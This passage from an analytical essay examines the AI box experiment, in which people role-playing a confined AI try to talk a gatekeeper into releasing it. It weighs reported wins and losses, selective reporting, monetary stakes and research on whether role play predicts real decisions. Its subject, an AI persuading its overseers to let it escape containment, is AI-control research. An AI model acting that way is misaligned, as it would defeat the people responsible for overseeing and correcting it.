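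pinkgothic had expected to lose, felt like a fraud for days, and asked a colleague, Alexandra Surdina, to review the session. She found one problem. The players had agreed that the gatekeeper character led the project and that the people who built the AI were competent, which may have encouraged Tarwedge to trust it. Alexei had worried about a backstory of this kind. Surdina doubted that this had decided the game and counted it as a win for the AI, but she and pinkgothic thought the rules should supply a neutral setting.

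The first reader to comment wrote that they would never have done what this gatekeeper did, which was roughly the reaction Yudkowsky had feared. But the same reader thought the log showed "very convincingly" what would happen with a real boxed AI, because even if they wouldn't let it out, somebody else would. Another reader had gone from thinking it very unlikely that a sane person of average intelligence would release an AI to thinking it very likely. A third still didn't believe the result but accepted that it seemed real, and was confused.

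Some readers of the log were confident that they would have held out, but they still learned something about other people. Yudkowsky's secrecy prevented both reactions. One reader said that if the aim was to make an escape seem plausible, publishing a log like this did far more than refusing to say what happened. The same reader suspected that Yudkowsky enjoyed seeming like a mysterious magician.

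pinkgothic did not think the approach would work on everyone. Several people at a community weekend said that it would not sway a pure consequentialist, someone who judges an act only by its results. The ideal gatekeeper of the expected-value problem is that sort of person. If they were right, the only published release shows an appeal that moved Tarwedge and would have left the puzzle's solver where they were.

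The discussion also shows how easily people get the record of past games wrong. One reader mentioned an earlier log by a player called Khoth, whose method had "apparently won once". A reply, apparently from Khoth, said that it had not. In 2011, Arepo knew of Yudkowsky's two wins from 2002 but not of the two losses he had described in 2008.

### What a bare report leaves open

Most reports include little more than who played and who won. A commenter on datawitch's post pointed out that, without more detail, "I let the AI out" is weak evidence that anyone was persuaded. The AI player might have paid the gatekeeper to say so. The gatekeeper might have been willing to look weak-minded so that more people would fear AI, or might have given in too easily for reasons that would not apply to a real guard.

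Arepo reported that a friend similarly suspected gatekeepers of releasing Yudkowsky's AI as a public warning. DanielLC objected that Yudkowsky and every gatekeeper would have had to lie, and that Yudkowsky was extremely averse to lying. But a gatekeeper who did this could truthfully report releasing the AI. Yudkowsky's statement that he did not "violate the spirit of the experiment" is a better reply, because an appeal to publicity would surely have violated it.

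Other gatekeepers may have played along because they wanted an interesting evening. Tuxedage admitted that he had expected gatekeepers to care more about learning something than about winning, and that he was surprised by how much the anonymous gatekeeper cared about winning. People who pay $300 to play presumably want the experience, and Tuxedage later wondered whether his gatekeepers praised him because they wanted to feel they had spent their money well.

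Readers also disagreed about whether the strong emotions in these reports were believable. One reader could not imagine how a fictional conversation could upset two healthy people so badly, and leaned towards thinking the players had made it all up. Another replied that people cry over novels they know to be fiction. That comparison makes the distress easier to believe, but it also suggests that the gatekeepers were responding as people do to a story.

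Dull refusals are missing from the record simply because people aren't eager to write up two hours of saying no. A commenter on datawitch's post who had "predictably" won as gatekeeper wondered how many people fail to report such wins. Another had won "with ease" against a friend in about 2015. The anonymous gatekeeper in the game with the nanobots found it uninteresting and gave no summary, and we know of that refusal only because the loser described it.

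Selective reporting could greatly inflate the release rate. The table shows six releases in 15 games, or 40 per cent. If people had played 96 games, six of which ended in release, and had written up every release but only one refusal in ten, the table would look the same, but the true release rate would be about 6 per cent. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, tells gatekeepers that they should win by default and calls the exceptions a statistical anomaly, which fits the lower figure better.

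The rules varied too. Yudkowsky's protocol lets a gatekeeper answer "k" to every message without considering it, or browse other sites during the game. Tuxedage disliked this and banned both. pinkgothic's game, and apparently SoundLogic's, used his stricter rules. They make it harder for a gatekeeper to win by not paying attention, so a release under them is not quite the same result as one under Yudkowsky's.

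The commenter who listed the possible explanations also suggested that, if both players agreed, a trusted third party could read the log and publish only a few facts, such as whether the AI player had bribed the gatekeeper and whether the gatekeeper had given in because they wanted to spread the word about AI safety. That way, the players wouldn't have to publish an embarrassing conversation.

A LessWrong member read the SoundLogic log and confirmed that the players had followed the rules, and Alexei did the same for the anonymous game. But the rules allow a gatekeeper to release the AI for any reason, so a gatekeeper could follow them and still be playing along. Alexei was also hardly neutral, because he had just played Tuxedage and come away full of admiration. Even an ideal reader could see only what the players had typed, and a gatekeeper who privately decided that a release would be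 good publicity might leave no sign of that in the log.

### How far one report should move a reader

One of the forum users whom Yudkowsky quotes concluded that Yudkowsky either had faked the tests or was "some kind of evil genius". How much weight to give each possibility depends on how often people would report that the AI had been released when nobody had been persuaded to release it.

Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that skilled AI players can ever persuade a gatekeeper who is sincerely trying to refuse. Suppose also that, if they can, such persuasion succeeds in 20 per cent of games. Let s be the chance that a gatekeeper who has not been persuaded reports a release anyway, whether to play along, for publicity or for money.

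If skilled players can persuade people, the chance that a game produces a reported release is 0.2 + 0.8s. If they can't, it is s. Under Bayes' rule, the reader's new odds are the starting odds, here 1 to 9, multiplied by the ratio of the first chance to the second.

| | Trusting reader | Suspicious reader |
|---|---|---|
| Value of s | 0.1% | 20% |
| Chance of a reported release if persuasion works | 20.08% | 36% |
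| Chance of a reported release if it doesn't | 0.1% | 20% |
| Ratio | About 201 | 1.8 |
| Belief after one report | 96% | 17% |

The suspicious reader multiplies prior odds of 1/9 by 1.8 and gets 0.2, which is odds of 1 to 5, or 17 per cent. The same report moves the trusting reader from 10 to 96 per cent. Both are reasoning correctly, and they will keep disagreeing until they agree on how often gatekeepers play along.

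Unreported refusals weaken the evidence for both readers. Suppose people played 30 games and each reader learns only that at least one ended in release. If persuasion never works, the trusting reader should still put the chance of at least one false release at 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3 per cent. If persuasion does work, a release somewhere in 30 games is almost certain. The likelihood ratio falls to about 34, and the trusting reader ends up 79 per cent confident that persuasion works, instead of 96. The suspicious reader would expect at least one false release in 30 games even if persuasion never worked, and so stays at 10 per cent.

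Having the third party check the log for bribery and playing along would help the suspicious reader most. If passing that check reduced s from 20 to 2 per cent, a single release would have a ratio of 0.216/0.02 = 10.8 and would raise this reader's probability from 10 to 55 per cent. A second release without the check would raise it only from 17 to 26 per cent. Even that assumes the two reports are independent, which is doubtful because many of the gatekeepers belonged to one community and worried about the same risk.

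### What a release refutes

If Ra really persuaded datawitch to let the AI out, then datawitch was wrong to think "nobody could persuade me", however many other gatekeepers hold out.

This does not strictly refute anyone else's claim. Sly, the would-be gatekeeper who expected to beat even a superintelligence, could reply that he is not datawitch. But he would need a better reason than being unable to imagine losing, because datawitch could not imagine it either, and Tarwedge had put the chance of losing at zero. A commenter told Alexei that not understanding how people lose may be a good predictor of losing, whereas someone who understood how and could explain why the same approach wouldn't work on them would have some grounds for confidence. Alexei then played and won, with the help of his amendment to the rules, so the predictor can be wrong.

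A refusal is much weaker evidence for the opposite claim, because the speaker who failed was only human. A chess player learns very little about their chances against a world champion by beating a neighbour, but a good deal by losing to one.

The two gatekeepers who beat Tuxedage also came away less confident that they could hold out against a stronger opponent. Alexei put the chance that a boxed superhuman AI would beat him at 99 per cent before his game and more than 99.9 per cent afterwards. The anonymous gatekeeper's estimate rose from 50 per cent to more than 80.

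Releasing the AI in a game does not by itself show that a real guard would do the same. A commenter told datawitch that they had obviously known they were not letting a malign superintelligence loose on the world, and asked how the game could show what they would do if they believed otherwise. datawitch agreed that the stakes were lower in the game but thought the gatekeeper's task was much easier too, partly because a real guard would have to hold out as a full-time job.

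datawitch did not claim that these differences cancel out, and called the releases "at least weak evidence" about a superintelligence. That seems about right. The easier task matters if gatekeepers give in because they are worn down or outwitted, since a guard would face more of both. It matters much less if they give in because nothing real depends on their answer. The gatekeeper who won with ease in 2015 expected to hold out far longer to prevent the end of the world than for "$25 and some internet points".

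## Whether outside stakes make the game more realistic

Yudkowsky got out of the box in both of the games with $10 or $20 at stake, but in only one of the three with thousands of dollars at stake. The larger stakes may have frightened the later gatekeepers into behaving more like real guards, or may have given them a reason to ignore the AI that real guards wouldn't have.

### Five games and their stakes

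In 2002 only Yudkowsky risked any money, and a gatekeeper who released the AI just didn't receive the handicap he had offered to pay. In 2008 he wrote that people had begun offering him thousands of dollars to play, such as $5,000 if he could convince them to release the AI. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, then played three games on those terms. Carl Shulman released the AI, but Russell Wallace and D. Alex did not. Yudkowsky then stopped playing because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose.

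Shulman thought the stakes in these three games were more than a hundred times as high as in the earlier ones. His estimate fits the $5,000 example, though neither man gave the exact sum for each game.

The later bets also ran the other way, since the gatekeeper paid if they released the AI. At the end of the protocol, Yudkowsky allows an even bet, in which the gatekeeper could lose money too. Yudkowsky, who had won both of his games by then, calls this a "more severe handicap" for the AI player and asks why the AI player would need one.

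If any amount of money is at stake, a gatekeeper player who cares only about money does best by refusing to let the AI out, whatever the AI player says. So if larger stakes changed what gatekeepers did, the earlier gatekeepers must have been weighing more than money.

### The gatekeeper who didn't mind losing

Shulman later explained that he had meant to be indifferent to the stakes and had played because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He suspected that Wallace and Alex were less indifferent. He told Yudkowsky that Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone with "a meaningful outside-of-game motive to win", whether money or status, and that beating Shulman had made Yudkowsky overconfident enough to accept the next two challenges.

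On this account, the sum matters less than how much the gatekeeper minds losing it. That would explain why thousands of dollars did not stop Shulman from releasing the AI. But it could also explain any result if we infer after each release that the gatekeeper did not mind losing the money. Shulman did better by making a prediction. He would bet against Yudkowsky in any random high-stakes game, even if the gatekeeper was eager to boast online about winning. He made an exception for gatekeepers who had put their money in escrow, presumably because they would already think of it as gone.

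Yudkowsky conceded part of this. He called higher-stakes games "hard enough already" and presumed that people who had not offered the bet themselves would be much less willing to lose the money. If so, the people who came to him with $5,000 were unusually willing to lose it, and two out of three still kept the AI in the box.

Money could also affect the result by making gatekeepers stop on time. One would-be gatekeeper thought that if they lost, it would be because they were too curious to end the conversation, and that they would be more likely to indulge that curiosity if they could afford the stakes. In every game of known length that ended in a release, the gatekeeper kept talking after the minimum time was up. Someone with $5,000 to lose has a strong reason to leave at the two-hour mark, and can do so without being unusually resistant to argument.

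Shulman also concluded from the losses that Yudkowsky had no persuasive superpower. He took them as evidence against the suspicion that Yudkowsky had arranged his wins with the gatekeepers, since someone who had done that would be unlikely to go on to risk large sums and lose. This is a good reply to the charge of collusion, but it does not rule out a gatekeeper who played along without being asked. Yudkowsky would not have known, and he could have been as overconfident as Shulman thought he was.

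### What a bet does to the decision

One reader took the five results to mean that people become "mostly immune" to Yudkowsky once they feel some real fear and are no longer just roleplaying. On this view, the releases at $10 and $20 show how people behave in stories, and a guard with the world at stake would hold out even better than Wallace and Alex did.

Another reader drew the opposite conclusion while defending Shulman, whom someone had accused of not taking the game seriously. This reader argued that if the gatekeeper character became convinced that releasing the AI was for the best, the character would have no reason to refuse, but a player with money on the game still would. The reader therefore thought the game was most realistic without stakes, as long as the player can pretend to be in the situation.

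We can illustrate the conflict with the earlier numbers, where a disaster is 99 times as bad as a friendly AI is good. The table gives the value of releasing the AI relative to refusing.

| Chance that the AI is friendly | For the character | For the player, no bet | For the player, $5,000 bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −40 | $0 | −$5,000 |
| 99.5% | +5 | $0 | −$5,000 |

At 95 per cent, the bet and the story both favour refusing. At 99.5 per cent, the character should open the box, but the player loses $5,000 by doing so. Because the bet rewards refusing whatever the facts of the story, a refusal under it is weak evidence of what the player would have done as a guard.

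The zeros in the table are a weakness of the argument for playing without stakes. They remove the player's reason to refuse to release the AI without replacing it. A player with nothing to lose can decide as the guard would, but can just as easily release the AI out of boredom, politeness or curiosity. The argument therefore depends on the proviso about being able to pretend, which no rule can enforce.

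The claim that fear makes people immune assumes that they know which choice to fear. Wallace and Alex risked losing money, and they knew exactly how to avoid it. A guard who fears a disaster may not know whether releasing the AI or refusing would lead to one. Refusing is frightening too if the AI is probably friendly and thousands of people die every day because they lack its help. When asked whether the importance of stakes meant that the game differed seriously from reality, Shulman agreed, but called it "something of a two-edged sword", because a real gatekeeper would have real incentives to release the AI as well as real disincentives. He still supported boxing, and thought the game provided a bit of evidence but didn't show that boxing was useless.

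Players could write a bet that gives the gatekeeper player reasons both to release the AI and to refuse. Suppose a third person draws one card from a pack of 200, of which 199 are marked "friendly" and one "unfriendly", and shows it only to the AI player. The gatekeeper player wins $10 for releasing a friendly AI, loses $990 for releasing an unfriendly one, and gets nothing for refusing. Releasing the AI is then worth $5 on average, which matches the character's payoff at 99.5 per cent. If ten of the 200 cards are marked "unfriendly", releasing the AI loses $40 on average.

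Under this bet, the player's financial incentives would match the character's incentives in the story. The AI player would want to get out whichever card came up, so an ideal gatekeeper could work out the right answer before the conversation and stick to it. If real gatekeepers started with the right answer and ended with the wrong one, we could measure how the conversation sways people, separately from what they ought to do. The bet would not reproduce a guard's dread, since nobody could lose more than $990.

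A real AI might also have something to lose by trying to escape. In another discussion, someone argued that if an AI has even a 1 per cent chance of talking its way out, no other precaution can push the risk below 1 per cent. Shulman replied that other precautions could make the AI less likely to try. A prisoner with a 1 per cent chance of escaping, who would be executed if he failed, might well stay put, and people might design an AI that would not take such a gamble. The other person answered that prisoners do try when their situation is bad enough, and mentioned a man who had escaped from a North Korean camp. Shulman suggested making it fairly good for the AI to stay in the box. The game leaves out these considerations, because an AI player who fails loses only some money and a little pride, and so has little reason not to try.

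### Why five games cannot settle it

Yudkowsky's later games had larger stakes, but they also had gatekeepers with different beliefs and an AI player with a different motive. In the protocol, Yudkowsky says he plays only against people who advocate boxing a transhuman AI and cannot imagine how one could persuade them. The people who later offered thousands did not seem to him sincerely convinced of that. They were curious, and he was tempted by the money.

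The order of the games also matters, because Yudkowsky won the first three and lost the last two. Money accounts for every result except the Shulman game, whereas a change after the third game would account for all five. He might have become overconfident, prepared less, or met two stubborn people.

Chance would explain the pattern in Yudkowsky's games nearly as well as any of these. If money made no difference and three of the five gatekeepers were going to release the AI, there would be ten ways to choose which three. Both low-stakes games end in release in three of them, so the pattern would occur by chance 30 per cent of the time.

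Other people's games add little evidence. Tuxedage took the two highest bidders as opponents and lost to both. Among all the games whose stakes we know, the AI got out in one of the five with hundreds or thousands of dollars at stake, and in three of the five with $20 or less. If stakes made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would still appear about 26 per cent of the time. Both of Tuxedage's games also had other complications, since one opponent, Alexei, controlled the facts of the story, and the other, who was anonymous, had studied Tuxedage's earlier posts. The $750 that Alexei stood to lose would have gone to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported Yudkowsky's work. Someone who would happily give the institute that much anyway has less reason to hold out.

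An experimenter could separate these causes by recruiting gatekeepers first and then assigning them to high or low stakes at random. That would take far more than five games. If high stakes cut the release rate from 40 per cent to 20 per cent, the experimenter would need roughly 80 games at each level of stakes for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

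### Bets that nobody took

datawitch's account of losing to Ra without any money at stake, *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, prompted several readers to offer some. One would bet at ten to one that no opponent could get out, staking at least $10,000 against $1,000 and at most $100,000 against $10,000, with a LessWrong member acceptable to both sides as referee. This reader thought that gatekeepers who release the AI don't really care about keeping it in, and predicted that nobody would take the bet. A second offered $10,000 against $1,000, and a third was willing to make a similar bet. Two more offered $50, one of whom had already won as gatekeeper and wanted an opponent who had won as the AI.

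Nobody in the discussion accepted the large bets, and no report of such a game seems to have appeared since.

At odds of ten to one, an AI player profits on average if the chance of winning is above one in 11. Yudkowsky won one of his three high-stakes games. At that rate, an AI player would make an average of about $2,667 on the smallest of these bets. If skilled AI players believed they could win that often, they were passing up a large expected profit.

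But people turn down good bets for ordinary reasons. The AI player had to risk at least $1,000, and Ra could not afford a sum large enough to matter to datawitch. Losing also hurts, and Yudkowsky wrote that it wrecked him for that day and the next. The lack of takers fits Shulman's prediction that the AI player will fail against anyone who really wants to win, but it doesn't test the prediction, because nobody played.

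Another reader suggested a way around the problem of the poorer player. The gatekeeper could pay if the AI got out, and the players could raise the sum until the gatekeeper minded losing it. If they were friends who didn't care which of them had the money, it could go to a charity the gatekeeper would rather not support. This would make the gatekeeper want to win, but it has the same flaw as the $5,000 bet, because the gatekeeper would have to pay even when the story made releasing the AI the right decision.

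### What paying participants does in other experiments

Economists have argued for decades about whether experiments without real money are informative. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that paid participants nothing, a little or a lot according to their performance. The most common finding was that payment had no effect on average performance, although higher pay usually made results less variable. Payment often helped in judgment tasks where more effort improves performance. It also made people less generous and less inclined to take risks. Camerer and Hogarth treat generosity and risk-taking as ways of presenting oneself well.

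That last finding is the most relevant to gatekeepers. Releasing the AI can be generous to an opponent who has argued hard for hours, and within the story it is a gamble. If money discourages both generosity and gambling, it should reduce releases even when the gatekeeper understands the AI's arguments no better. The lower variability also suggests fewer releases, if releases mostly come from a few gatekeepers who behave unusually. This is an extrapolation, since none of the 74 experiments was an AI box game.

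Real money also influences people more than imagined money. *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024) describes a study that offered people different bonuses for sharing their data. The experimenters asked those who refused whether they would share for the next higher amount, then compared their answers with the choices of people actually offered that amount. Raising the bonus had a larger effect on the real choices. A gatekeeper player with a bet weighs a real $5,000 against an imaginary catastrophe or cure, so the bet may well influence the player more than its size alone would suggest.

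Researchers who study how people make decisions with AI help face a similar difficulty, and some use penalties to simulate high stakes. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of such studies, finds that researchers mostly set base pay and bonuses by rules of thumb. It also reports doubts about whether payments create real stakes or make a study more realistic, and recommends controlled experiments to find out.

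If large stakes made people reason better, we could expect a real guard to find the right answer more often than a gatekeeper player does. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested whether higher stakes improve reasoning, using 1,236 college students in Nairobi. The students did tasks that people often get wrong, including one on base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how likely something was before the latest evidence came in. Some received no performance pay, some could earn the standard laboratory amount, and some could earn a hundred times that, which was more than a month's income.

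The students offered the most money took 40 per cent longer to answer but did only slightly better, or no better. Enke and colleagues note that experts had predicted larger improvements. The high payments did not come close to removing the errors in any task.

These students had to work out the right answer before they could earn the money. Wallace and Alex had an easier task because they knew from the start that refusing would save them thousands of dollars, and typing "no" takes no skill. A real guard would be more like the students, because the guard has to remember how likely the AI was to be friendly before it began talking, which is the sort of thing people forget. The Nairobi results suggest that having everything at stake would make the guard think longer but not much better.

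## How well role play predicts what people do

The roleplay reading depends on people behaving roughly the same when acting a part as they would in the real situation. Nobody can check this for the gatekeeper, because there is no record of a real guard talking with a superhuman AI and then deciding whether to release it. But researchers have staged other situations with known outcomes, including strikes, a takeover bid and a famous experiment with electric shocks, and compared the actors' behaviour with what really happened.

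### Six disguised conflicts

Kesten Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared role play with the sort of expertise that the puzzle reading relies on. Green used six real conflicts. Dutch artists occupied a museum to get government support, American football players wanted 55 per cent of their clubs' revenue, and nurses went on strike over pay. An appliance manufacturer hoped to sell through a supermarket chain, the managers of a steel company disagreed about buying new plants, and regulators wanted the maker of the drug Panalba to withdraw it.

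Four of the descriptions came from earlier work by J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher. Both men disguised the conflicts without changing anything important. Green based the steel company on a television documentary about British Steel, and a professor who had once worked there judged the disguised version accurate. Green used real names in the nurses' dispute at first, but invented new ones after a volunteer withdrew because they were unhappy about playing a real person. He also threw out a game theorist's forecast about the artists because the game theorist had recognised the case.

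Each description came with a list of three to six decisions that might have ended the conflict, and a forecast was correct if it matched the actual decision. Random picks would have been right 27 per cent of the time on average. Green emailed the material to game theorists and gave it to other people, mostly students, who used their unaided judgement.

The role players, also mostly students, each received one role and read it before reading about the conflict. They then met the others in character, usually for an hour or less, and could improvise as long as they stayed in the role. The group's decision became its forecast, so most players forecast the outcome without trying to. If time ran out before the group decided, they wrote down what they thought it would have decided.

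On average across the six conflicts, the role plays matched the real decision 64 per cent of the time, the game theorists 37 per cent and the unaided judges 28 per cent. Green also tried a scoring system that gave some credit for forecasts close to the real decision. Under that system, the role plays got 10.5 out of 12 points and the game theorists got 2.

It is less clear that game theory itself did badly. Green had written to 558 addresses, and only 21 game theorists sent forecasts. They spent an average of nearly 40 minutes on each conflict, and those who spent longer or had more experience did little or no better. Five economics students read the game theorists' accounts of how they reached their answers and rated how far each had applied game theory, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average rating was 2.2. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting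 decisions in conflicts*, accepted that there was no evidence that anyone had built a formal model.

Even if game theory had predicted people's decisions far less accurately than role play, that would only have been a reason not to use it to forecast what gatekeepers will do, not evidence against reading the AI box experiment as a logic puzzle.

### The critics and the follow-up

The *International Journal of Forecasting* printed several commentaries with Green's paper. *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog post about George Wright's commentary, also reports Gary Bolton's objection that role play depends on game theory, because designing a role play requires some knowledge of game theory.

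This is hard to accept literally. Armstrong got the artists' story from a newspaper, and writing it up required no theorem. But a role-play designer has to specify who the parties are, what they want and what they can decide, and a game theorist starts with the same questions. Yudkowsky's protocol for the AI box experiment leaves several of these questions open, which is why Normal_Anomaly's game ended inconclusively.

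Wright suggested that role players without any expertise had done so well because people have plenty of experience of real conflicts but see its relevance only once they are caught up in a simulated one. A gatekeeper player has presumably dealt with persistent salesmen and pleading friends, and two hours with an AI player might well bring that experience to mind. It is unclear how much of it would apply to a superhuman AI.

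Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, defended the study and pointed out that the Panalba case was unusual. Its players were all directors of one company, with no opponent, and it was the only case in which the game theorists did better than the role players, by 84 per cent to 76. Without it, the role players were right 61 per cent of the time and the game theorists 28 per cent, about the same as chance. But Armstrong was hardly neutral, since he had supplied much of the data and, with the editor's permission, had promised Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green dealt with the reviewers' concerns.

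Two other commentaries, by Ido Erev and colleagues and by Paul Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might do better on other kinds of conflict. Green responded in 2005 by adding three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had already tried to predict. These were an employee's grievance about her pay grade, one telephone company's bid to take over another, and a dispute in which Syria and Iraq nearly went to war over the water of the Euphrates. He also dropped Panalba and gave only half credit for a supermarket answer that covered two of the possible decisions.

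| Conflict | Chance | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' protest | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Football pay | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Supermarket plan | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Pay grievance | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Water dispute | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' strike | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
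| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

Role play was the most accurate method in all eight conflicts, which few people would have guessed. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 audience members how accurate they expected the forecasts to be. The median answers were 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role players.

Researchers may have picked conflicts because they ended surprisingly, which would make any method based on expectations look bad. The decisions in the artists and supermarket conflicts did surprise people, since the unaided judges did much worse than chance on them. Green checked for this problem by splitting the eight conflicts into the four that game theorists found easiest and the four they found hardest. Role play cut their errors by 49 per cent in the easy half and 45 per cent in the hard half, so its advantage did not come only from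 the surprising cases.

Most of this work comes from Green and Armstrong, so it would still help if someone else repeated it. In *Embroiled in a conflict*, a reply to the commentaries, Green (2002) said that a replication by advocates of game theory would be valuable.

With an average of 62 per cent, nearly two role plays in five ended differently from the real conflict. Green got much better predictions by taking the most common decision among all the groups, which was right for seven of the eight conflicts. A single box game is therefore a poor forecast of what a guard would do, even if role play works as well for guards as it did for nurses. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, half of them with a different description of the situation, to see whether the wording affects the outcome. People have played more box games than that, but almost every pair had its own backstory and often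 its own rules.

Like role play, comparison with similar past cases beat guessing. In the doctoral thesis *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, Green (2003) had experts search systematically for such cases, and their forecasts were right 45 per cent of the time. Comparing the AI with real prisoners, who argue for their release and rarely get it, suggests that the gatekeeper will refuse. Forecasts based on role play should take this comparison into account.

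### Thinking about a role and acting it

Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, tested whether the role players did better simply because they had thought about each side's position. He gave 48 pairs of people the role descriptions for the artists' and supermarket cases and asked them to discuss the conflict from the decision makers' point of view before predicting the outcome. Their predictions were almost identical to those of people who had seen no role descriptions.

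*Role Thinking* reports a larger test with nine conflicts. When students tried to imagine themselves in the parties' positions, naval postgraduates were right 31 per cent of the time and second-year university students 33 per cent. Guessing would have been right 28 per cent of the time. Groups that acted out the conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time.

The Panalba case shows how far a role can move people from what they say they would do. Armstrong asked 71 people what they would do as individuals, and 2 per cent said they would keep selling the drug and fight any ban. When 83 groups played the company's board, 76 per cent chose to do this, as the real company had, and none withdrew the drug. In another study, 44 people imagined being a director and sending in a vote for a meeting they could not attend. Of these, 39 per cent voted to withdraw the drug, but none of the groups that met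 as a board in the same study did.

Person1 was sure they could always say no, and datawitch was just as sure before the game with Ra, but both were only imagining the guard's job. Such predictions have often been wrong, and acting the situation out, as Person2 proposed, has predicted what people do much more accurately.

But this only supports games in which the gatekeeper player acts the part, because Green told his players to stay in character. The trolling session Sly planned would have had little in common with what they did.

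Armstrong could not say whether players should act as they themselves would in the role or as they think the real person would. The choice can change the outcome substantially, so he advised running some sessions each way and having less confidence in the forecast if the results differ. The AI box protocol doesn't specify either approach or give the gatekeeper a temperament, so each player has to decide how much of their own character to bring to the role.

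### Role play instead of deception

Social psychologists began arguing about role play in the 1960s, when many of their experiments depended on lying to participants. Herbert Kelman objected in 1967 that deception was unethical and would stop working once people came to expect it. He suggested telling participants the truth and asking them to act as if the situation were real. Jonathan Freedman replied in 1969 that this would only collect people's guesses about how they would behave, which might well be wrong.

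The obvious test was Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which a researcher told volunteers to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but the volunteers did not know this, and 65 per cent went up to 450 volts. When Milgram asked 14 psychology students how many people would go that far, they guessed 1 per cent, which supports Freedman's distrust of guesses.

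Don Mixon then staged the experiment with 30 people who knew they were acting. Armstrong reports that 80 per cent of them were fully obedient and that their average maximum shock was 421 volts, compared with 405 in Milgram's experiment. With so few people, chance could easily account for the difference. Mixon's actors were therefore not reproducing the students' guess. Daniel Geller re-enacted several versions of the experiment in 1978 and also got results broadly similar to Milgram's.

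Armstrong found seven studies, including Mixon's, in which people role-played classic experiments on topics such as obedience, conformity and bargaining. Six produced results similar to the originals. He also describes an experiment in which some juries believed that their verdict would decide a real case of misconduct at a university. One in 12 of these juries convicted. None of the mock juries did, although about half of the mock jurors had thought the defendant guilty before deliberating. Deliberation changed many jurors' minds, but believing that the verdict counted seems to have made little difference.

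These results partly answer Freedman's objection. They show that acting can reproduce real behaviour that people fail to predict. But one of the seven studies did not match the real result, and nobody could have known which one without also running the real experiments. There is no real experiment to compare with the AI box role play.

Mixon thought that Milgram's volunteers obeyed because they had good reason to trust that a university laboratory would not let anyone come to serious harm, despite the screams. If so, his actors may have matched the volunteers because both groups believed that no one was in real danger. A gatekeeper player believes this too, but a guard who thought that opening the box might end the world would not, so we could infer little about that guard from Mixon's success.

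### What the gatekeeper thinks the game is for

In 1962 Martin Orne, a psychiatrist who studied hypnosis, argued that people in an experiment try to work out what it is meant to show and then act accordingly. He called the cues they rely on demand characteristics. When Orne asked acquaintances to do five push-ups as a favour, they asked why, but people he asked to do them as part of an experiment asked where to do them. He also gave volunteers about 2,000 sheets of additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working until he returned. Orne gave up after five and a half hours, while they were still adding.

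People who will do that for a researcher might also let an imaginary AI out for an opponent who has spent the evening trying to win its release, since they know what that opponent hopes to show.

Green's role players may have guessed that he wanted role play to do well, but they did not know how the nurses' strike had ended, so they could not tell which decision would help him. The box game differs because the gatekeeper knows which answer would please the AI player. Mixon's study falls between the two, because an actor who had heard of Milgram's results would have known what to reproduce.

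Armstrong cites Philip Zimbardo's mock prison as an example of how realistic role play can be, since Zimbardo stopped it early for fear that a guard might harm a prisoner. But in 2019 Thibault Le Texier reported from the experiment's archives that the researchers had told the guards how to treat the prisoners. At least some of the cruelty that had looked like a natural response to the role was cooperation with the people running the study.

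In the box game, though, some cues encourage the gatekeeper to refuse. The gatekeeper has usually said beforehand that nobody could persuade them, and often gets money for being right. In his commentary on Green, Armstrong cites a 1970 study by Harold Sigall and colleagues, who found little sign that participants try to help the experimenter and concluded that they mainly want to look good. A gatekeeper could look good either way, because some readers would admire a player who listened to an argument and changed their mind, while others would think that player a sucker. Either decision might therefore reflect the views of the people around the gatekeeper more than anything the AI player wrote.

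Orne asked some people to pretend to be hypnotised, and observers could not tell them apart from people who really were. An experimenter could run a similar test with the AI box by secretly telling half of the gatekeepers to resist in earnest and the other half to pretend to be persuaded at a moment of their choice. If readers of the logs could not tell which releases were genuine, publishing logs would not settle whether gatekeepers had really changed their minds.

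### Imagined and real choices

The gatekeeper's decision is also a moral one, and people's real moral choices can differ sharply from the ones they imagine. In 2012 Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues studied a choice between keeping some money and sparing another person electric shocks. People were much more willing to keep the money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. The more detailed the hypothetical situation was, the closer people's answers came to real behaviour. This supports Sandberg's suggestion to give the box game a proper setting and Normal_Anomaly's advice to agree on a backstory.

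In 2018, Dries Bostyn and colleagues gave participants a dilemma in which a machine would shock five mice unless they pressed a button to shock a single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the participants did not know that. Among those who faced the real machine, 84 per cent pressed the button, compared with 66 per cent of those who only read about it.

In both studies, people held less firmly to a rule against causing harm when the choice was real. A gatekeeper who imagines never opening the box may overestimate themselves in the same way. However, neither study involved anyone trying to persuade the participants, and both compared real choices with answers to hypothetical questions, which are less involved than a two-hour conversation with the AI.

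Bostyn and colleagues also found that people's answers to standard hypothetical dilemmas did not predict what they did about the mice. If box games are like those dilemmas, a laboratory that hired gatekeepers who had refused to release the AI might get guards no more reliable than anyone else.

People acting a part in pretend danger still behave differently from how they would in real danger. A writer on the economics website Econlib, about to play a soldier in Vietnam at a games convention, expected to risk the character's life repeatedly to save comrades, and gave this as an example of how differently people act in games and in real life. Most of the conflicts Green studied were about pay, sales and status. A student can easily imagine wanting more money, but fear of death is much harder to act.

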